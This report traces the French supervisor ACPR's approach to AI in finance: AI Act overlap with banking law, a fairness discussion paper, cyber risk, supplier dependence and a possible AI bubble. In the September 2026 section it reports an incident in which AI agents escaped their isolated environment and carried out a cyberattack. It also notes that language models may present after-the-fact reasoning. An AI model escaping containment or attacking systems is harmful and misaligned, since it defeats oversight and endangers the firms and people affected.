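France also has to designate its authorities. The government's scheme of 9 September 2025 included the ACPR, according to the ACPR's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), and a bill adapting French law to EU law was to confirm the choice. The Sénat passed the bill at first reading after a debate in February 2026. On 1 July the ACPR still described its role as an assumption, subject to Parliament's approval. Beau did not mention this condition in September, when he said the ACPR would take on the task from December 2027. Since the Act favours financial supervisors, a different choice would be surprising.

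### February 2025: mostly familiar risks

On 4 February 2025, Beau told a Paris audience that firms could handle most of AI's risks with their existing controls, but that explainability and fairness were new issues (Beau, 2025, *The foundations of trustworthy AI in the financial sector*). This had also been the main message of his December 2024 speech.

He now added that the ACPR would combine its checks under the Act with its prudential supervision. He also mentioned the environmental risk from generative AI's high energy use, and thought firms should therefore use AI only when they needed it.

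Beau argued that regulating AI's risks would make France and Europe more competitive in the long run, because "without regulation, there can be no trust" and innovation would not last. He gave no figures to support this. Officials at other regulators have taken different views, though not in reply to Beau. Belling (2026), an official of the Czech National Bank, considers the EU's rules broadly suitable but warns in *Scaling AI in Czech finance* that overlapping reporting and uncertainty about documentation could cause problems, especially for smaller firms. In the same magazine, Simon Walls of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority wrote that the authority would not add rules on AI unless specific problems emerged.

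His claim that firms were well prepared has some support. The HCJP, the legal committee of the Paris financial centre, also began its *Rapport sur les impacts juridiques et réglementaires de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) with the financial rules that already applied to AI. But firms did not always comply fully with such rules. Beau had cited DORA as part of the sector's preparation, yet when the ACPR sent 175 firms a questionnaire on it in 2025, several did not consider themselves fully compliant, and some had no plan for becoming so.

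### October 2025: check once, then look under the hood

In Lisbon on 27 October 2025, Beau addressed the overlap between the AI Act and financial law. The European supervisory authorities had spent nearly a year comparing the two and had found no major contradictions. In *A compass to guide us toward intelligent AI supervision*, Beau (2025) wanted supervisors to focus on what the two sets of rules had in common, so that firms would have to prove or report the same thing only once.

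His example was the risk management system that the Act requires for high-risk AI. The Act lets firms combine this with similar requirements in other EU laws. For a bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants, his approach would work as follows:

| Part of the system | Existing rules | What the bank adds for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Internal governance, processes and controls | CRR and CRD, the EU's main banking laws | Nothing, once it meets those laws |
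| Cyber risk | DORA | Nothing, once it meets DORA |
| Discrimination | Treated as new | How it identifies and manages this risk |
| Opacity of the algorithm | Treated as new | How it identifies and manages this risk |

Supervisors would share their findings instead of repeating each other's checks. For a large French bank, the ECB, which supervises the bank's governance, would have to cooperate with the ACPR, which would enforce the AI Act.

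The approach would save work, but it works only if a check made for one purpose also serves another. Banking law mainly aims to keep banks sound, while the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could have an efficient procedure for approving new models that doesn't include checking whether they treat applicants fairly. Beau allowed for this by treating discrimination as a new risk, but supervisors would also have to identify all the other new risks.

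He also said that the ACPR could concentrate on systems that posed significant risks, because market surveillance is selective. For some of them it would go beyond the paperwork and carry out "under-the-hood" inspections of the algorithm. In July 2026 the ACPR was still developing a method for these inspections, with four priorities: performance and robustness, explainability, fairness, and cybersecurity and privacy.

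### November 2025: AI outside the high-risk category

The following month, in the law journal article *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector*, Beau (2025) pointed out that the high-risk category covers little of finance. It leaves out automated trading, business lending, fraud prevention, anti-money-laundering measures, and home and car insurance. The ACPR can supervise AI in such areas under existing financial law, which applies whatever technology a firm uses. Beau acknowledged that in practice this oversight was not yet "very comprehensive".

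The ACPR told firms more directly in July 2026 that it already had these powers but was not yet using them. It added that their most common uses of AI were not those the Act classes as high-risk. The later date is therefore no reason to put off all AI supervision until December 2027.

The best evidence on how widely firms use AI is the ACPR's 2025 survey of nine banking institutions and 35 insurers, which covered current and planned uses, including generative AI. Beau said that nearly all banks and insurers had AI in operation, but the annual report gives no percentages. It is also unclear how much they used it, since a firm with one minor tool would count the same as one that relied on AI throughout its business.

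A study by the financial markets regulator (AMF, 2026) had similar findings. It received 100 responses from financial firms, listed companies, and law and audit firms. Among those providing financial services, 90 per cent used AI or planned to do so soon. More than half of the uses reported in the study were already in production.

Beau's article also describes the ACPR's own preparations. An internal task force was working on the law, organisation, cooperation with other authorities and auditing. Beau expected the ACPR to need help from a shared pool of government experts, research institutes and perhaps private companies. The ACPR's staff were already using AI to translate documents, transcribe telephone calls, analyse advertisements and do a first review of the reports that firms submit. In 2024 Beau had said that human supervisors would always have to do part of the analysis, and he now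 asked how large that part should be.

### The 2026 consultation on fairness

In spring and autumn 2025, the ACPR held workshops with volunteer banks and insurers to learn how they dealt with algorithmic fairness. The firms wanted public authorities, especially financial supervisors, to clarify the rules. Their request is the closest there is to an industry reply to Beau, and it supports his view that fairness needs more than the existing controls.

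On 1 July 2026, the ACPR published a discussion paper, *L'équité algorithmique dans le secteur financier* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), which does not state an official position. In it, Chhun, Fliche and Uri argue that leaving sensitive information such as gender out of a model is no longer enough, because AI can reconstruct it from other data. The slides for the July meeting give an example from car insurance, where men had a claim frequency of 8.94 per cent and women 8.20 per cent. A model without information on gender still showed a marked difference between men and women when it used two other variables, and with ten it almost reconstructed gender. The model was a logistic regression, so the problem does not depend on advanced AI.

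The insurer CNP Assurances had raised a similar concern in *Le risque algorithmique en finance* (2025), warning that AI in finance relies on historical data that are often biased or incomplete and can worsen existing inequalities.

Not every difference between groups is unfair, however. Chhun and his co-authors call any systematic difference a disparity. It becomes a bias if it departs from a relevant standard, such as a legal rule, and discrimination if the bias is unacceptable in its context. A model that uses income will often give two groups different average scores, which may be legitimate. To judge whether it is, a lender has to choose what should be equal:

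| Measure | What is equal between groups | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The share of applicants approved | Ignores whether applicants can repay |
| Separation | The error rates, so that applicants who can repay have the same chance of approval | May treat similar people from different groups differently |
| Sufficiency | The share of approved borrowers who can repay | May mean stricter criteria for disadvantaged groups |

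When groups differ in risk, no model can satisfy all three criteria. Suppose that 80 out of 100 applicants in group A can repay, but only 60 out of 100 in group B. In both groups, a lender approves 90 per cent of those who can repay and 20 per cent of those who cannot, which satisfies separation. The lender approves 76 people in group A (72 who can repay and 4 who cannot) and 62 in group B (54 and 8). Approval rates are unequal, and so is the share of approved borrowers who can repay, which is about 95 per cent in group A and 87 per cent in group B.

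The paper leaves the choice of measure to each firm and sets no universal limit on how large a difference may be. Under its guidance, firms should decide what they are trying to achieve, document their choices and take account of statistical uncertainty. The guidance is useful but may have disappointed firms that wanted clear rules.

Firms need sensitive data to find out whether a model discriminates, but data protection law restricts the use of such data. The 2026 changes to the AI Act allow more firms to use it to detect and correct bias, though only when strictly necessary.

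The ACPR's *Discussion paper “Algorithmic Fairness in the Financial Sector” Consultation questionnaire* (2026) asked for responses by 30 September, and the ACPR planned to publish a summary by the end of the year. It also planned to hold workshops on explainability from summer 2026, each based on AI systems a firm already used, and to publish a discussion paper by early 2027.

That work will have to address a problem that Jean-Michel Loubes of the research institute Inria raised at the July meeting. A large language model can produce a convincing explanation for an answer without showing how it reached that answer. Loubes warned that the reasoning such models display tends to justify their answers after the fact. If so, a bank could not satisfy an auditor simply by presenting the model's own explanation.

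### September 2026: frontier AI

On 9 September 2026, Beau gave two speeches to an association of securities lawyers in Paris. In *Intelligence artificielle* (Beau, 2026), he still considered DORA a robust framework for managing computer risk, and noted that the AI Act added cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. But he said these rules were "probably" not enough for the most advanced models, because even their developers had difficulty controlling the dangers. He cited an incident that summer in which AI agents escaped their isolated environment and carried out a cyberattack.

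According to Beau, the ACPR was arguing internationally for three safeguards:

- developers should release the most powerful models gradually and under control
- only "trusted partners", for example at the level of the G7, should have access at first
- Europe and others should develop independent means of evaluating the models

This went well beyond his speech of February 2025 but did not contradict it. That speech was mainly about how banks and insurers managed the AI they used, while he was now also concerned with how companies outside finance develop and release AI. The ACPR cannot order an AI developer to delay a release, so it has to persuade others.

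Beau did not say who would choose the trusted partners or whether banks would be among them. In his other speech that day, he said banks increasingly need the same models to defend themselves. Banks that had to wait for access might be less prepared for an attacker who already had a comparable model.

### Cyber defence and foreign suppliers

The other speech, *Cybersécurité* (Beau, 2026), dealt with a dilemma banks face in using AI to secure their software. Frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find weaknesses in a bank's software and write fixes, but to make full use of them, the bank often has to give them very broad access to its systems. This access creates a new way in for attackers and could transfer valuable information to a few suppliers outside Europe.

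Beau saw the same danger in cloud computing and other digital services. A single failure can affect many firms at once, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million computers in July 2024. A firm that outsources too much may lose the skills to judge its supplier, and the supplier can raise prices once the firm depends on it. Beau also noted that the French government was now considering a scenario in which American digital services were cut off. He thought French financial firms had perhaps been more careful than others, since they had generally kept control of their most critical systems.

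The first year of incident reports under DORA supports his concern about suppliers. Firms reported nearly 200 major incidents to the ACPR in 2025, of which about 60 per cent involved an IT provider and only about 15 per cent were malicious. The figures do not show how many providers were foreign, so they are better evidence of dependence on suppliers in general than on American ones.

In June 2026 the ACPR wrote to the sector's trade federations about cyber defence. According to Beau, it mainly recommended basic measures: exposing fewer systems to attack, securing access to them, improving detection and having at least a minimum ability to respond to incidents. It also advised firms to install patches faster, because attackers were taking less time to exploit new weaknesses.

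In his speech he added that firms should list their critical dependencies. Depending on what they found, they could use several cloud providers, keep important data and applications on their own servers, choose open-source software or prepare a way to leave a supplier. He also mentioned a group set up by large German financial firms to audit cloud providers together, which gives each firm more influence than it would have alone.

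Beau wanted supervisors to set an example in their own choice of technology. He could act on this because his responsibilities at the Banque de France had included its information systems since June.

### A possible investment bubble

In his speech on AI that day, Beau also returned to financial stability. In 2024 he had warned that firms using similar tools might all buy or sell at once. He now added that investors might have put too much money into AI itself. He warned that markets could fall in a disorderly way if expectations changed suddenly, though he did not say that there was a bubble. He also said that AI might cause more companies to fail in some sectors.

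He distinguished this from the effect on the wider economy. In the United States, building data centres was raising investment, economic activity and inflation. The effects in Europe were probably smaller and harder to separate from other changes, so he saw no short-term reason to alter monetary policy.

David Henry Doyle, head of policy at S&P Global, wrote in the same 2026 magazine as Belling that data centre transactions over the previous five years totalled $450 billion, financed with more than $300 billion of debt. If the data centres earned less than expected, both the companies that owned them and their lenders could lose money.
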